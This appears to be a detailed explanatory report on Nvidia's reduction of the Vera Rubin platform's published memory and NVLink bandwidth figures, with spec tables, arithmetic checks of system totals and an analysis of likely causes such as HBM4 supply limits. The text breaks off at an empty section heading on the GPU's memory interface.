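# Nvidia's reduction of Vera Rubin's memory and interconnect bandwidth

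## What Vera Rubin is and why its bandwidth matters

In October 2026 the chip company Nvidia lowered two published figures for Vera Rubin, its newest AI hardware. The memory bandwidth of each processor went from 22 to 19.2 terabytes per second (TB/s), and the bandwidth of the links between processors went from 3.6 to 3.0 TB/s. Amir (2026) reported in *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* that the company had made the change quietly, by editing the specification sheet.

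Bandwidth is the amount of data that a connection can carry each second. A processor running a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT or Claude, can spend much of its time waiting for data to arrive. Lower bandwidth can therefore slow the model even though the processor's calculating speed is unchanged. The size of the slowdown depends on which connection is delaying the processor.

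### From the chip to the rack

A graphics processing unit, or GPU, does a very large number of simple calculations at once, which is what AI models require. *NVIDIA Rubin GPUs Bring 10x Increase in Agentic AI Performance Versus Blackwell* (Mujtaba, 2026) describes the Rubin GPU as two dies in one package, with 336 billion transistors in total. A die is a single piece of silicon, and each of these two is about as large as a chipmaking machine can print in one exposure.

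Eight stacks of HBM4, the fourth generation of high-bandwidth memory, sit beside the dies. Each stack contains twelve memory chips of 3 gigabytes (GB) each, so it holds 36 GB, and the whole GPU holds 288 GB. Ordinary server memory sits on separate modules some distance from the processor and connects to it through relatively few wires. An HBM4 stack is faster because it sits inside the processor's own package and has 2,048 data connections, all very short. The data rate of a single connection is called the pin speed.

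The links to other chips are on two small extra pieces of silicon at opposite ends of the package, according to SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm. One connects to the CPU, and the larger one handles NVLink, Nvidia's connection between GPUs, now in its sixth generation. The two figures that Nvidia lowered therefore belong to physically separate parts, and a problem with the memory stacks would not by itself explain a slower NVLink.

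A superchip combines two Rubin GPUs with one Vera CPU, an 88-core general-purpose processor whose main job here is to keep the GPUs supplied with data. Kyle Aubrey, Nvidia's director of technical marketing, writes in *Inside the NVIDIA Rubin Platform* that the GPUs can use the CPU's memory, up to 1.5 TB of it, as an extension of their own. But the CPU's memory delivers at most 1.2 TB/s, about a sixteenth of what one GPU now gets from its HBM4, and the two GPUs have to share it.

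Each tray holds two superchips, and eighteen trays make up the main product, the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack with 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and 20.7 TB of HBM4. Switches inside the rack connect every GPU to every other through NVLink, and Nvidia markets the rack as one computer. The HGX Rubin NVL8, which has eight GPUs, is closer to a conventional server. According to Nvidia's June 2026 datasheet, it is available with either a Vera CPU or an x86 processor, the type that Intel and AMD make. A four-GPU version, the NVL4, is for scientific computing.

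### Who runs it

It is hard to say when Vera Rubin went into production because Nvidia has used the phrase "full production" for several different moments. In a press release of 16 March, Nvidia (2026) applied it to the platform's seven chips. On 31 May, Nvidia (2026) said Vera Rubin was "ramping into full production". In late October, the company told the press that the NVL72 was in full production and had been shipping to customers since the previous week, according to the Brazilian report *Nvidia quebra o silêncio sobre specs do Vera Rubin* (TecStudio, 2026).

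Some customers had working racks well before that. Nvidia's running series of posts about the launch lists racks at CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle and Nebius, all of which rent computing power to others. In July, Nvidia reported that CoreWeave was the first AI cloud to get an NVL72 running and validated. Ineffable Intelligence, a London startup that works on reinforcement learning, was already using Google's first machines, while Nebius had only just received its first rack, in Finland. These were most likely early systems, with volume shipments starting in October, though Nvidia has not made that distinction so clearly.

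Much larger installations are coming. The French AI company Mistral is adding thousands of Rubin GPUs. In Japan, Nvidia is working with a company named Noetra on a national facility with 27,500 of them, equivalent to about 380 NVL72 racks. The revision reached buyers at an awkward time, with some racks running, others in transit and many more on order.

### Three numbers that are easy to confuse

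A specification sheet for an AI chip has three headline quantities, and people mix them up constantly.

Calculating speed is measured in petaFLOPS (PFLOPS), each equal to a million billion floating-point operations per second. Nvidia rates the Rubin GPU at 50 PFLOPS for inference, which means running a finished model, and 35 PFLOPS for training. Both ratings apply to NVFP4, a compact format that stores each number in about four bits.

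The inference rating of 50 is higher than the training rating of 35 partly because Nvidia counts them differently. Its footnotes label the training rating "dense" and the inference rating "sparse", which means it assumes data that lets the chip skip some of the work. On earlier chips, programmers had to force half of the values to zero to reach the sparse rating. SemiAnalysis reports that hardly anyone did, because the models lost accuracy. Rubin instead relies on what Aubrey calls adaptive compression, which the hardware carries out itself.

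Memory capacity, in gigabytes, is how much data the GPU can hold, which determines whether a model fits on the chip. How long the chip takes to go through the model depends on memory bandwidth, the speed at which the GPU can read or write that data. Nvidia's current specification page lists both in one row, as "288 GB HBM4 | 19.2 TB/s". For the single GPU, Nvidia kept the capacity and calculating speed as they were in June and lowered only the rates at which data moves.

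The ratio of compute to memory bandwidth matters more than any single figure. Even at its lower compute rating of 35 PFLOPS, the chip can do about 1,800 calculations for every byte that arrives from memory at 19.2 TB/s. A program that does fewer calculations per byte leaves part of the chip idle. Engineers call such a program memory-bound because faster memory would speed it up but more computing power would not.

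### Why generating text is hard on memory

Language models are memory-bound for much of their work because they generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A model consists of weights, the billions of numbers set during training, which are organized in layers. To produce a token, the GPU combines the current input with the first layer's weights, feeds the result into the next layer, and continues through the last layer, which yields the new token. That token then becomes the input for another pass through all the layers. In ordinary operation, the GPU cannot start on a token until it has finished the previous one.

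A large model's weights take up hundreds of gigabytes, too much to fit in the memory on the GPU die, which is very fast but very small. The weights therefore stay in the HBM4 stacks, and the GPU has to fetch them again for every step.

Engineers call this phase decode. A four-bit weight takes up half a byte and is used in two calculations per token, a multiplication and an addition. For one user, that is about four calculations per byte, on a chip that could do 1,800 per byte.

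Reading the user's input, a phase called prefill, is usually limited by computing speed rather than memory bandwidth. The whole prompt is there from the start, so the GPU can process thousands of its tokens together and use each weight thousands of times per fetch. A cut in memory bandwidth should therefore slow decode much more than prefill. A service that summarizes long documents in two sentences should slow down less than one that writes long answers to short questions.

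The standard remedy for the decode problem is batching, in which companies that run models process many users' requests in the same step, so the GPU reads the weights once for all of them. Batching helps much less with the stored context, which the GPU also has to read.

A model computes each new token from the tokens before it. Recalculating the intermediate results for all those earlier tokens at each step would be very wasteful, so the GPU stores them in the key-value cache, or KV cache. In a standard model, the GPU reads this cache at every step, and the cache grows with every token. Each conversation mostly has its own cache, so the GPU has more to read when it processes a larger batch.

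Long contexts make this worse. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* describes contexts of hundreds of thousands or even millions of tokens, and reports that work on the KV cache is becoming a bottleneck. Nvidia now sells a separate storage rack largely to hold such caches. *Vera Rubin NVL72*, a January 2026 analysis, lists decoding with a large cache among the tasks that would benefit from Rubin's faster memory. By the same logic, those tasks could lose the most performance when the memory is slower than Nvidia first stated.

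### Why GPUs have to talk to each other

A model with a trillion weights, at four bits each, takes up about 500 GB before it stores any context, and one Rubin GPU holds 288 GB. Nvidia's performance projections use Kimi K2.5, which has a trillion weights, and an unnamed model twice as large. Models of this size have to be spread over several GPUs. Operators often use more than the minimum because each extra GPU adds its own memory bandwidth, and all the GPUs can read their shares of the weights at the same time.

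Splitting a model across GPUs adds communication between them. If several GPUs each hold a slice of every layer, each computes only part of that layer's result, and they have to combine the parts before the next layer can begin. They do this at every layer, for every token.

Many of the largest models also divide the work among sub-networks called experts. In these mixture-of-experts models, some layers contain many experts, and a small routing component picks a few of them for each token. This reduces calculation because most of the model is not used for any given token, but it doesn't reduce the memory capacity required, since any expert might be needed next.

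When the experts are on different GPUs, each token's data has to travel to the GPUs that hold its chosen experts, and the results have to travel back. With many users in a batch, nearly every GPU sends data to nearly every other. A faster link shortens this exchange but doesn't eliminate it, so Nvidia's statement that the NVL72's NVLink "removes that constraint", which uses the model DeepSeek-R1 as its example, is marketing. The same passage gives the rack's total NVLink bandwidth as 260 TB/s, one of the figures Nvidia has since lowered.

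Vera Rubin systems use two kinds of link. Scale-up links, which use NVLink 6, connect the GPUs within one system so tightly that they can work almost as one processor. Scale-out links connect separate systems into a larger cluster through network cards and switches that use the InfiniBand or Ethernet networking standards. Nvidia's current page lists 3 TB/s of NVLink bandwidth and 0.45 TB/s of network bandwidth for each GPU in the NVL72, so even after the reduction, the links inside the rack are more than six times as fast as those between systems.

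Operators try to keep the parts of a job that exchange the most data inside one rack, because the network between racks is slower than NVLink. Training a large model can occupy thousands of GPUs, which have to exchange results from their separate portions of the data, so some of the traffic must cross the slower network. Nvidia slightly raised its bandwidth figure for that network in the same revision, which helps traffic between racks but not exchanges that stay on NVLink.

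### Targets and production figures

Chip companies publish specifications long before they ship a product because customers need the numbers to plan buildings, power supplies and budgets. These early figures are target specifications, which describe what engineers aim to achieve with memory stacks and other parts that suppliers may not yet make in quantity. A production specification is the figure the company states for hardware it ships in volume. It can easily be lower than the target because every unit shipped has to meet it, not just the best ones in the laboratory.

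In a statement that TecStudio relayed, an Nvidia representative explained the October revision by calling the earlier figures preliminary architectural targets and the new ones what the system sustains in qualified volume production. A footnote in the June datasheet supports at least the first part of this explanation. It reads "Preliminary information" and adds that all values are upper limits and may change.

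Still, a customer could understandably miss it. That footnote dates from three months after Nvidia announced that the chips were in full production, which most people would take to mean that the design and its specifications were final. Aubrey's technical introduction, one of the more detailed public accounts of the platform, also still gives the old figures of 22 TB/s for memory and 3.6 TB/s for NVLink.

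## Establishing which figures changed

Press accounts of the revision have mixed up figures for different Vera Rubin systems, so this section starts from Nvidia's own documents. The June datasheet lists the old figures for every Rubin system. The product page, as of late November, lists the new ones for the single GPU, the superchip and the NVL72.

The new figures for the NVL8 come from press reports. *Módosultak az NVIDIA Vera Rubin specifikációi* (HardverFokusz, 26 October 2026), in Hungarian, relays a comparison by the Chinese outlet IT Home. *NVIDIA скорректировала характеристики GPU Rubin, снизив пропускную способность HBM4 и NVLink* (ServerNews, 3 November 2026), in Russian, relays an article by the American site ServeTheHome. Both give the same new memory capacity and bandwidth. IT Home and ServeTheHome were presumably reading the same Nvidia table, so their agreement makes a copying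 error unlikely but doesn't confirm that the table is right.

| System | Figure | June 2026 | After the revision | Change as printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin GPU (as in the NVL72) | Memory bandwidth | 22 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s | −12.7% |
| | NVLink | 3.6 TB/s | 3.0 TB/s | −16.7% |
| | Scale-out network | 0.4 TB/s | 0.45 TB/s | +12.5% |
| | Memory capacity | 288 GB | 288 GB | none |
| | NVFP4 inference | 50 PFLOPS | 50 PFLOPS | none |
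| | NVFP4 training | 35 PFLOPS | 35 PFLOPS | none |
| Superchip (2 GPUs) | Memory bandwidth | 44 TB/s | 38.5 TB/s | −12.5% |
| | NVLink | 7.2 TB/s | 6 TB/s | −16.7% |
| | Scale-out network | 0.8 TB/s | 0.9 TB/s | +12.5% |
| | Memory capacity | 576 GB | 576 GB | none |
| NVL72 (72 GPUs) | Memory bandwidth | 1,580 TB/s | 1,400 TB/s | −11.4% |
| | NVLink | 260 TB/s | 216 TB/s | −16.9% |
| | Scale-out network | 28.8 TB/s | 32.4 TB/s | +12.5% |
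| | Memory capacity | 20.7 TB | 20.7 TB | none |
| | NVFP4 inference | 3,600 PFLOPS | 3,600 PFLOPS | none |
| HGX Rubin NVL8 (8 GPUs) | Memory bandwidth | 176 TB/s | 130 TB/s | −26.1% |
| | NVLink | 28.8 TB/s | 24 TB/s | −16.7% |
| | Scale-out network | 1.6 TB/s | 1.8 TB/s | +12.5% |
| | Memory capacity | 2.3 TB | 2.0 TB | −13.0% |
| | NVFP4 inference | 400 PFLOPS | 400 PFLOPS | none |
| | NVFP4 training | 280 PFLOPS | 270 PFLOPS (one report only) | −3.6% |

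The June datasheet has no network figure for a single GPU. The 0.4 TB/s in the table is half of the superchip's 0.8.

In June, 28.8 TB/s was both the NVLink total of the NVL8 and the network total of the NVL72, so anyone updating a spreadsheet could confuse the two. The NVLink total has since fallen to 24 TB/s, and the network total has risen to 32.4 TB/s.

Nvidia also changed some wording. HardverFokusz noticed that the Vera CPU's memory, listed as 1.5 TB in June, is now "up to" 1.5 TB, and the rack's 54 TB now has the same qualifier. The June figures were no firmer, because a footnote about preliminary values applied "up to" to all of them. The current specification table no longer has that footnote. Nvidia now qualifies the CPU memory but not the bandwidth figures, which suggests it regards 19.2 and 3.0 TB/s as final.

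### Checking the totals

A system's total should equal the figure for one GPU multiplied by the number of GPUs. A gap too large to be rounding means that the systems really differ or that somebody made a mistake.

The old memory figures are consistent. Two GPUs at 22 TB/s make 44, eight make 176, and 72 make 1,584, which Nvidia printed as 1,580. At the new figure of 19.2 TB/s, 72 GPUs make 1,382, which Nvidia prints as 1,400. Nvidia rounded the old total to the nearest ten and the new one to the nearest hundred, which makes the rack's memory bandwidth appear to fall by 11.4% instead of 12.7%, the actual fall for both the rack and each GPU. Dividing 1,400 by 72 also gives 19.4 TB/s per GPU, slightly more than Nvidia promises.

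The superchip's 38.5 TB/s is also a little odd, since twice 19.2 is 38.4. The unrounded figure for one GPU is most likely just under 19.25 TB/s. The difference is about a quarter of one percent, too small to affect any decision.

The new NVLink figure of 3.0 TB/s per GPU gives 6 TB/s for the superchip, 24 for the NVL8 and 216 for the NVL72, which match Nvidia's totals exactly. Nvidia had rounded the NVL72's old total up from 259.2 TB/s to 260, so the reduction looks like 16.9% but is actually 16.7%, or one sixth. Every system lost the same share of its NVLink bandwidth, but the NVL8 lost a far larger share of its memory bandwidth than the others did.

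### The eight-GPU server

Eight GPUs at 19.2 TB/s would have a combined memory bandwidth of 153.6 TB/s. The reported total for the NVL8 is 130 TB/s, which is 15% lower, too large a difference to be rounding. The memory capacity doesn't match either. Eight GPUs with 288 GB each would have 2.3 TB, but the new figure is 2.0 TB. The new totals come to about 16 TB/s and 250 GB per GPU.

One missing memory stack per GPU is the obvious explanation for the reported 2.0 TB and 130 TB/s. A full GPU has eight 36 GB stacks, each of which now supplies 2.4 TB/s. With seven stacks, a GPU would have 252 GB and 16.8 TB/s, and eight such GPUs would have 2.02 TB and 134 TB/s. These totals match the reported figures when rounded to two digits, as Nvidia did with the rack's 1,400 TB/s.

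Nexithon Technologies' *Nvidia's Rubin ships 13% less memory bandwidth than the launch deck promised* (2026) reads the capacity figure in the same way and treats the missing stack as a fact. Nvidia has not confirmed it, so it is still an inference, but a missing stack would explain both the capacity and the bandwidth. If all eight stacks were in use, each would have to hold about 31 GB, and a stack of 3 GB chips cannot have that capacity. Ten chips per stack would give 30 GB, for a server total of 1.92 TB, which Nvidia would more naturally print as 1.9. The bandwidth would also need a separate explanation, because each of the eight stacks would have to run about 15% slower than the same kind of stack in the NVL72.

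The totals can't show whether Nvidia leaves the eighth stack out of the package or installs it and switches it off. They also don't establish that the remaining stacks run at full speed. If 130 is an exact figure and not a rounded 134, those stacks run about 3% slower than the ones in the rack.

Rounding also exaggerates the widely repeated figure of a 26% cut, which appears in reports such as PCWPlus' *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait*. The drop from 176 to 134 TB/s is just under 24%. About half of that comes from the slower memory now in all Rubin systems, and the other half from the lost stack.

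"Rubin GPU" therefore no longer fully describes a product. Each GPU in an NVL8 should have roughly 36 GB less memory and 2.4 TB/s less memory bandwidth than the 288 GB and 19.2 TB/s listed on Nvidia's NVL72 page. In June there was no such difference. Nvidia's HGX platform page then listed 288 GB and 22 TB/s for a single GPU, directly below the NVL8's totals.

The same page shows how much the cut affects comparisons with older servers. Nvidia advertised the NVL8 as having 1.6 times the memory of the HGX B200, an eight-GPU server from its previous generation, Blackwell. The NVL8 now has 2.0 TB to the B200's 1.4 TB, or about 1.4 times as much. Its advertised NVLink advantage has fallen from 2 times to 1.7 times. The HGX B300, the later and larger of the two Blackwell servers, has 2.1 TB, so the NVL8 now has slightly less memory than the server it follows.

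Months before the revision, two of Nvidia's pages gave different memory bandwidths for servers with eight Rubin GPUs and 2.3 TB of memory. The page for Nvidia's own-brand DGX server listed 160 TB/s in February and still did in June, when the HGX page listed 176 TB/s. That is 20 TB/s per GPU against 22. The lower figure matches Windows Report's *NVIDIA Reportedly Reduces Rubin HBM4 Bandwidth Target Amid Supply Constraints*, which said early shipments would deliver closer to 20 TB/s per GPU than the 22 that Nvidia had worked up to from 13. For a customer who planned around the DGX figure, a drop to 130 TB/s would be a loss of 19%.

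Memory bandwidth would also show whether the four-GPU NVL4 has all its memory stacks. In June its figures were 88 TB/s of memory bandwidth and 14.4 TB/s of NVLink bandwidth. At the new rates, GPUs with all their stacks would give about 77 TB/s and 12 TB/s. If Nvidia instead lists about 67 TB/s for memory, the NVL4 has lost a stack per GPU as well.

### Whether calculating speed fell

The reports disagree on whether compute performance changed. Nexithon Technologies reports that training performance fell from 280 to 270 PFLOPS in NVFP4 and from 140 to 130 in FP8, an eight-bit number format. ServerNews reports that performance stayed at 50 PFLOPS for inference and 35 for training, and that Nvidia changed only the GPU's bandwidths.

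The numbers 280 and 140 are totals for eight GPUs. One GPU has a training rating of 35 PFLOPS in NVFP4 and 17.5 in FP8, and the June datasheet lists eight times those ratings for the NVL8. ServerNews was describing the single GPU. For the GPU and the NVL72, every calculation rating that appears in both the June datasheet and Nvidia's current page is unchanged, including the one for FP64, the 64-bit format that scientific simulations use.

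So if calculating speed fell at all, it fell only in the NVL8, and the evidence for that is thin. On every Rubin system in the June datasheet, the FP8 rating is exactly half the NVFP4 rating, but half of 270 is 135, not 130. Rounding could explain the mismatch if the true NVFP4 figure were between 265 and 270, which would make each GPU about 4 or 5% slower at training. A general slowdown of that size, for instance from a lower clock speed, should also have cut the inference rating from 400 to about 380, but Nexithon Technologies reports that it stayed at 400.

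Nvidia may have set the NVL8's training ratings separately, for reasons it has not given. A copying error is also possible, since 130 is the same server's new memory bandwidth. ServerNews and HardverFokusz both describe the changes to the NVL8 without mentioning a lower training rating. Until the figure can be confirmed in Nvidia's own table, either 280 or 270 is defensible for planning, and the difference between them matters far less than the memory cut.

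### Why the network figure rose

The scale-out figure is the only one in the table that improved, probably because Nvidia changed what it counts. It rose by exactly one eighth in every system shown, which the number of network adapters may explain.

The DGX version of the eight-GPU server has eight ConnectX-9 adapters, which connect it to the outside network. The old total of 1.6 TB/s equals 0.2 TB/s per adapter, or 800 gigabits per second in each direction. Nine such adapters would provide the new total of 1.8 TB/s. The NVL72's old total corresponds to eight adapters in each of its eighteen trays, and its new total to nine.

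The NVL4 fits too, although its figure seems to have risen much more, from 0.4 TB/s in the June datasheet to 1 TB/s, according to HardverFokusz. A footnote in that datasheet lists 800 gigabits per second of network bandwidth per GPU for the NVL4. For four GPUs, that is 0.4 TB/s in one direction or 0.8 TB/s in both directions combined, and Nvidia labels the network figures on its current page as bidirectional. A fifth adapter brings the bidirectional total to 1 TB/s.

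Nvidia probably did not add an adapter to every tray, because eighteen more adapters would have raised the chip count. The June datasheet and the current page both give the total number of Nvidia and HBM4 chips in an NVL72 as 1,296. The 36 superchips contain 1,080 of these, which leaves 216 for networking and other functions.

More likely, Nvidia has started counting a part that was already there. The best candidate is BlueField-4, a separate processor for network and storage tasks that Nvidia lists among the rack's components in both documents. Adding one per tray, at the same speed as a ConnectX-9, would produce the new figure exactly. Nvidia has not explained the increase, so this is an inference, though the arithmetic works for three different systems. If it is right, the GPUs can exchange data between racks no faster than before, and the extra 12.5% does not compensate for slower NVLink.

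The chip count also supports the 288 GB figure for the NVL72. Nvidia still counts 12 chips per GPU (four dies and eight memory stacks), so the GPUs in the rack have kept all their stacks.

### When Nvidia changed the figures

The old figures were still in place in June. The datasheet is marked June 2026, and the HGX page had the same numbers on 19 June. HardverFokusz published the earliest report of the change on 26 October. TecStudio had Nvidia's response by 29 October, and Amir's report followed two days later. Nvidia therefore made the edit sometime between 19 June and 26 October.

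ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) recorded the slides during Nvidia's August talk at Hot Chips, an annual conference on processor design. One slide still listed NVLink at 3.6 TB/s per GPU, so Nvidia either decided to lower the figure later or had not yet updated its presentations.

The memory figure may have changed earlier. Another slide described a 100-megawatt data center with 2 zettaFLOPS (2 million PFLOPS) of inference performance and 800 PB/s of memory bandwidth. At 50 PFLOPS per GPU, that is 40,000 GPUs, the number Nvidia's current page also gives. Dividing 800 PB/s by 40,000 gives 20 TB/s per GPU. The old rate of 22 TB/s would have given a total of 880 PB/s, which Nvidia is unlikely to have rounded to 800, whereas 19.2 TB/s would give 768 PB/s, which does round to 800.

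This suggests that Nvidia was already using a lower memory bandwidth figure in August, but rounding weakens the evidence. The same slide listed 11 petabytes of HBM4 for the site. At 288 GB each, that is enough for only about 38,200 GPUs. At the old 22 TB/s, their combined bandwidth would be 840 petabytes per second, which also rounds to 800. But the slide's training figure of 1.4 zettaFLOPS requires at least 38,600 GPUs, even with generous rounding. The old bandwidth can therefore produce the slide's numbers only if several figures were all rounded in the right direction. It is more likely than not that Nvidia was already using a lower figure in August.

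Nvidia's current page lists 12 petabytes of memory for the same site instead of 11. This does not indicate an upgrade, because 40,000 times 288 GB is 11.5 petabytes, which can be rounded down or up. The bandwidth figure of 800 petabytes per second did not change in the revision, as one would expect if Nvidia had originally calculated it from something close to 19.2 TB/s.

Nexithon Technologies reported on 17 November that Nvidia edited the product pages in September. It says it compared archived tables, but it gives no dates for individual copies. HardverFokusz says Nvidia published the new documents in October. Both could be correct if Nvidia updated some web pages in September and the rest of its documents in October, and reporters noticed only at the end of that month. The September date comes from only one secondary source, so it is safest to say that the published NVLink figure changed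 between Nvidia's August talk and 26 October. The memory figure on the specification pages probably changed at the same time, though Nvidia may have been using a lower one in its calculations for a while.

In an older quotation or planning document, the figures matter more than the exact date. A document that lists 22 TB/s for the GPU's memory, 3.6 TB/s for its NVLink, or 1,580 and 260 TB/s for the rack either predates the revision or hasn't been updated. A page's date is not a reliable guide, because Nexithon Technologies found in mid-November that Nvidia's own pages still disagreed with each other in at least one place.

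## Judging why the memory figure fell

Nvidia announced 13 TB/s of memory bandwidth for the Rubin GPU in March 2025 and raised the figure twice over the next ten months, to 22 TB/s, which it withdrew in October. The production figure of 19.2 TB/s is 13% below the highest target but 48% above the original one. Any explanation therefore has to cover why Nvidia raised its target so far as well as why it missed it.

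### Converting bandwidth to pin speed

Pin speed shows how hard the memory has to work, and anyone can calculate it from the published bandwidth. The formula is:

bandwidth in GB/s = number of stacks × 2,048 × pin speed in Gb/s ÷ 8

Each stack has 2,048 data connections and a byte has 8 bits, so every 1 Gb/s of pin speed gives a GPU with eight stacks 2.048 TB/s of bandwidth. A bandwidth of 19.2 TB/s therefore corresponds to a pin speed of 9.375 Gb/s, which is also the speed ServerNews lists.

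| Date | Memory bandwidth per GPU | Pin speed | Compared with the 8 Gb/s standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 13 TB/s | 6.3 Gb/s | −21% |
| September 2025 | 20.5 TB/s | 10.0 Gb/s | +25% |
| January 2026 | 22 TB/s | 10.7 Gb/s | +34% |
| First half of 2026 (press reports) | about 20 TB/s | about 9.8 Gb/s | +22% |
| October 2026 | 19.2 TB/s | 9.375 Gb/s | +17% |

The standard in the last column comes from JEDEC, the industry body that sets specifications for memory chips. The HBM4 standard specifies 8 Gb/s per connection, according to heise online's *SK Hynix manufactures HBM4 stacks with over 2 TByte/s in series production*. Eight stacks at that speed would supply 16.4 TB/s. Nvidia first planned for less than that, but every later figure, including the reduced one, is higher.

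The actual pin speed may be closer to 9.4 Gb/s, based on the 38.5 TB/s that Nvidia lists for two GPUs. *Ostuda krále umělé inteligence?*, a Czech analysis by Olšan (2026), puts the old target at 22 Gb/s per connection. That is much too high, because Olšan assumed 8,192 connections and eight HBM4 stacks have 16,384.

### How the target rose

Nvidia made the largest increase to Vera Rubin's memory bandwidth figure in September 2025. SemiAnalysis' *Another Giant Leap* describes a keynote in which the company confirmed 20.5 TB/s with memory at 10 Gb/s, up from 13 TB/s with memory rated at 6.4 Gb/s. The same month, Nvidia was pressing its suppliers for 10 Gb/s, and it was uncertain whether they could deliver, according to *NVIDIA Seeks to Raise HBM4 Specs in Response to AMD Competition* (2025) by TrendForce, a market research firm that follows the memory industry.

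TrendForce's *HBM4 Mass Production Delayed to End of 1Q26 By Spec Upgrades* (2026) reports that Nvidia then raised its requirement to more than 11 Gb/s in the third quarter of 2025, the same quarter as the 10 Gb/s request. At the CES electronics show in January 2026, Nvidia announced a memory bandwidth of 22 TB/s.

Nvidia originally asked for 9 Gb/s, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA upgrades Vera Rubin HBM4 bandwidth by 10%* (2026), which would have given 18.4 TB/s. The production hardware runs only about 4% faster than that, which makes the final figure look less strange.

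The requirement of more than 11 Gb/s was also higher than Nvidia needed, since 22 TB/s takes only 10.7 Gb/s. The difference of about 2% was presumably a safety margin. Memory that passes a test at one speed may produce errors at that speed after years in a hot server, so a careful buyer tests it at a higher speed than it will use.

All three HBM4 manufacturers have announced speeds above 9.375 Gb/s:

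- SK hynix stated "over 10 Gbit/s" for mass production, as heise online reported. At exactly 10, eight stacks would supply 20.5 TB/s.
- Micron announced 2.8 TB/s per stack, according to Mujtaba, in *NVIDIA Rubin & Rubin Ultra Platforms Facing Design/Spec Issues*. That is about 10.9 Gb/s per connection, or 22.4 TB/s for eight stacks.
- Samsung's parts run at 11.7 Gb/s, according to TweakTown's *Samsung officially ships HBM4 ready for NVIDIA's next-gen Rubin AI chips*, which would give 24 TB/s. Zuhair, in *Samsung’s HBM4 Officially Makes Its Way into NVIDIA’s Next-Gen Vera Rubin*, gives a maximum of 13 Gb/s.

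At their announced speeds, Samsung's and Micron's stacks could both have met the 22 TB/s target. But the announcements don't show how many stacks each company can make at that speed.

### What Nvidia said

According to TecStudio, an Nvidia representative told the hardware news site Wccftech that the old figure was a preliminary target and the new one is what volume production sustains. This explanation is plausible but vague. A system might fail to sustain 22 TB/s because the memory is too slow, the GPU can't communicate with it fast enough, or the package gets too hot. Nvidia did not name the part that fell short. It also did not explain why the eight-GPU server lost memory capacity, which has nothing to do with sustained speed.

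Calling the 22 TB/s figure "preliminary" is also generous to Nvidia. It was the third and highest target the company had published. Olšan notes that customers received their first samples in February and that Nvidia was still presenting 22 TB/s at the graphics conference SIGGRAPH in July. By then Nvidia had had months to measure real hardware.

Nvidia probably knew about the problem well before October, since its DGX page listed the lower figure in February. The representative also said that outside benchmarks had used the production specifications for months, which would mean that Nvidia had chosen the lower speed by then. Nvidia has not said when it made the decision or why it left the higher figure on its website.

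### Too few fast memory stacks

The best-supported explanation is that suppliers could not make enough memory stacks that ran reliably at 10.7 Gb/s. Stacks from the same production line vary in quality, and the manufacturer tests how fast each one can run. When a customer demands a higher speed, more stacks fail the test.

A made-up example shows why Nvidia might then prefer a lower speed. Suppose suppliers make 1,000 stacks, of which 600 work at 10.7 Gb/s and 950 work at 9.375 Gb/s. With eight stacks per GPU, Nvidia could build 75 GPUs at the higher speed or 118 at the lower one. The 118 slower GPUs would give Nvidia more to sell and have more total memory bandwidth (about 2,270 TB/s against 1,650). Reducing each GPU's bandwidth from 22 to 19.2 TB/s increases the total if it makes at least 15% more stacks usable.

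TrendForce wrote in September 2025 that Nvidia's main concern was supply, and that the company might abandon the faster specification if volumes were too low or if power use or cost rose too much.

Suppliers did run into difficulty after Nvidia raised its requirement above 11 Gb/s. TrendForce reported in January 2026 that all three had to change their designs and submit new samples. It expected mass production no earlier than the end of March, though it attributed part of the delay to Nvidia's decision to build more of its older Blackwell chips first. Nvidia maintained that its schedule had not slipped, according to Tom's Hardware's *HBM4 mass production delayed as Nvidia pushes memory specs higher*.

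The most specific evidence is *Vera Rubin*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis by Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026), dated 25 February, eight months before the revision became news. They wrote that memory suppliers were struggling to meet Nvidia's requirements and that initial shipments would probably have bandwidth closer to 20 TB/s. Their analysis deserves more weight than explanations written after October because it named a cause in advance and correctly predicted a lower figure.

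Chu and colleagues' forecast was less accurate about how long the shortfall would last. They expected it in the initial shipments, which suggests that later ones might reach 22 TB/s. Instead, Nvidia made an even lower figure its final specification, which a temporary problem at the start of production would not fully explain.

How orders are split among suppliers may matter more than the fastest speed any of them can reach. SK hynix was expected to supply about 70% of the HBM4 for the NVL72 and Samsung the other 30%, according to Windows Report. If most of SK hynix's stacks work at only a little over 10 Gb/s, there are too few of Samsung's faster stacks for Nvidia to meet the target.

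Nvidia could have put the faster stacks into a separate, more expensive product. TrendForce had suggested there might be different tiers of components. Mixing the two speeds within one rack would achieve little, since GPUs that share a model often have to wait for the slowest one. A separate rack would be a second product for Nvidia to qualify and support.

Micron's role is unclear. Chu and colleagues considered the company "effectively out of the picture" for Rubin's HBM4. But less than two weeks earlier, TrendForce's *HBM4 Validation Expected in 2Q26* (2026) had forecast that all three companies would qualify, with Samsung first. Mujtaba reports that Micron announced volume production of HBM4 for Rubin. If Micron is supplying large numbers of stacks at its announced speed, a shortage of fast memory is a weaker explanation for the lower figure.

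Mujtaba relays a more detailed rumor, from social media posts and the analyst Jeff Pu, that poor base dies from Micron and SK hynix caused the speed problem. The base die is the chip at the bottom of a stack, which controls the memory chips above it and sends their data to the GPU. A weak one could limit the speed of the whole stack even if the memory chips were good. TrendForce had noted that Samsung makes its base dies with an advanced 4-nanometer process, and it expected Samsung to produce a larger share of 10 Gb/s parts than its rivals. That fits the rumor, but no supplier has confirmed it.

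The supply explanation doesn't account for the last part of the drop, from 20 TB/s to 19.2 TB/s. With a safety margin of about 2%, stacks that pass at 10 Gb/s could run at 9.8 Gb/s, for a total of 20 TB/s, which matches both the February forecast and Nvidia's DGX page. No named source has explained the further 4% drop. SK hynix's typical stack may be worse than its announcement suggested, or Nvidia may have wanted a larger margin.

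The markings or supplier records for the memory in shipping racks could largely settle why the figure fell. If most stacks were rated for 10.7 Gb/s or more, slow memory would not be the cause.

### The GPU's own memory interface

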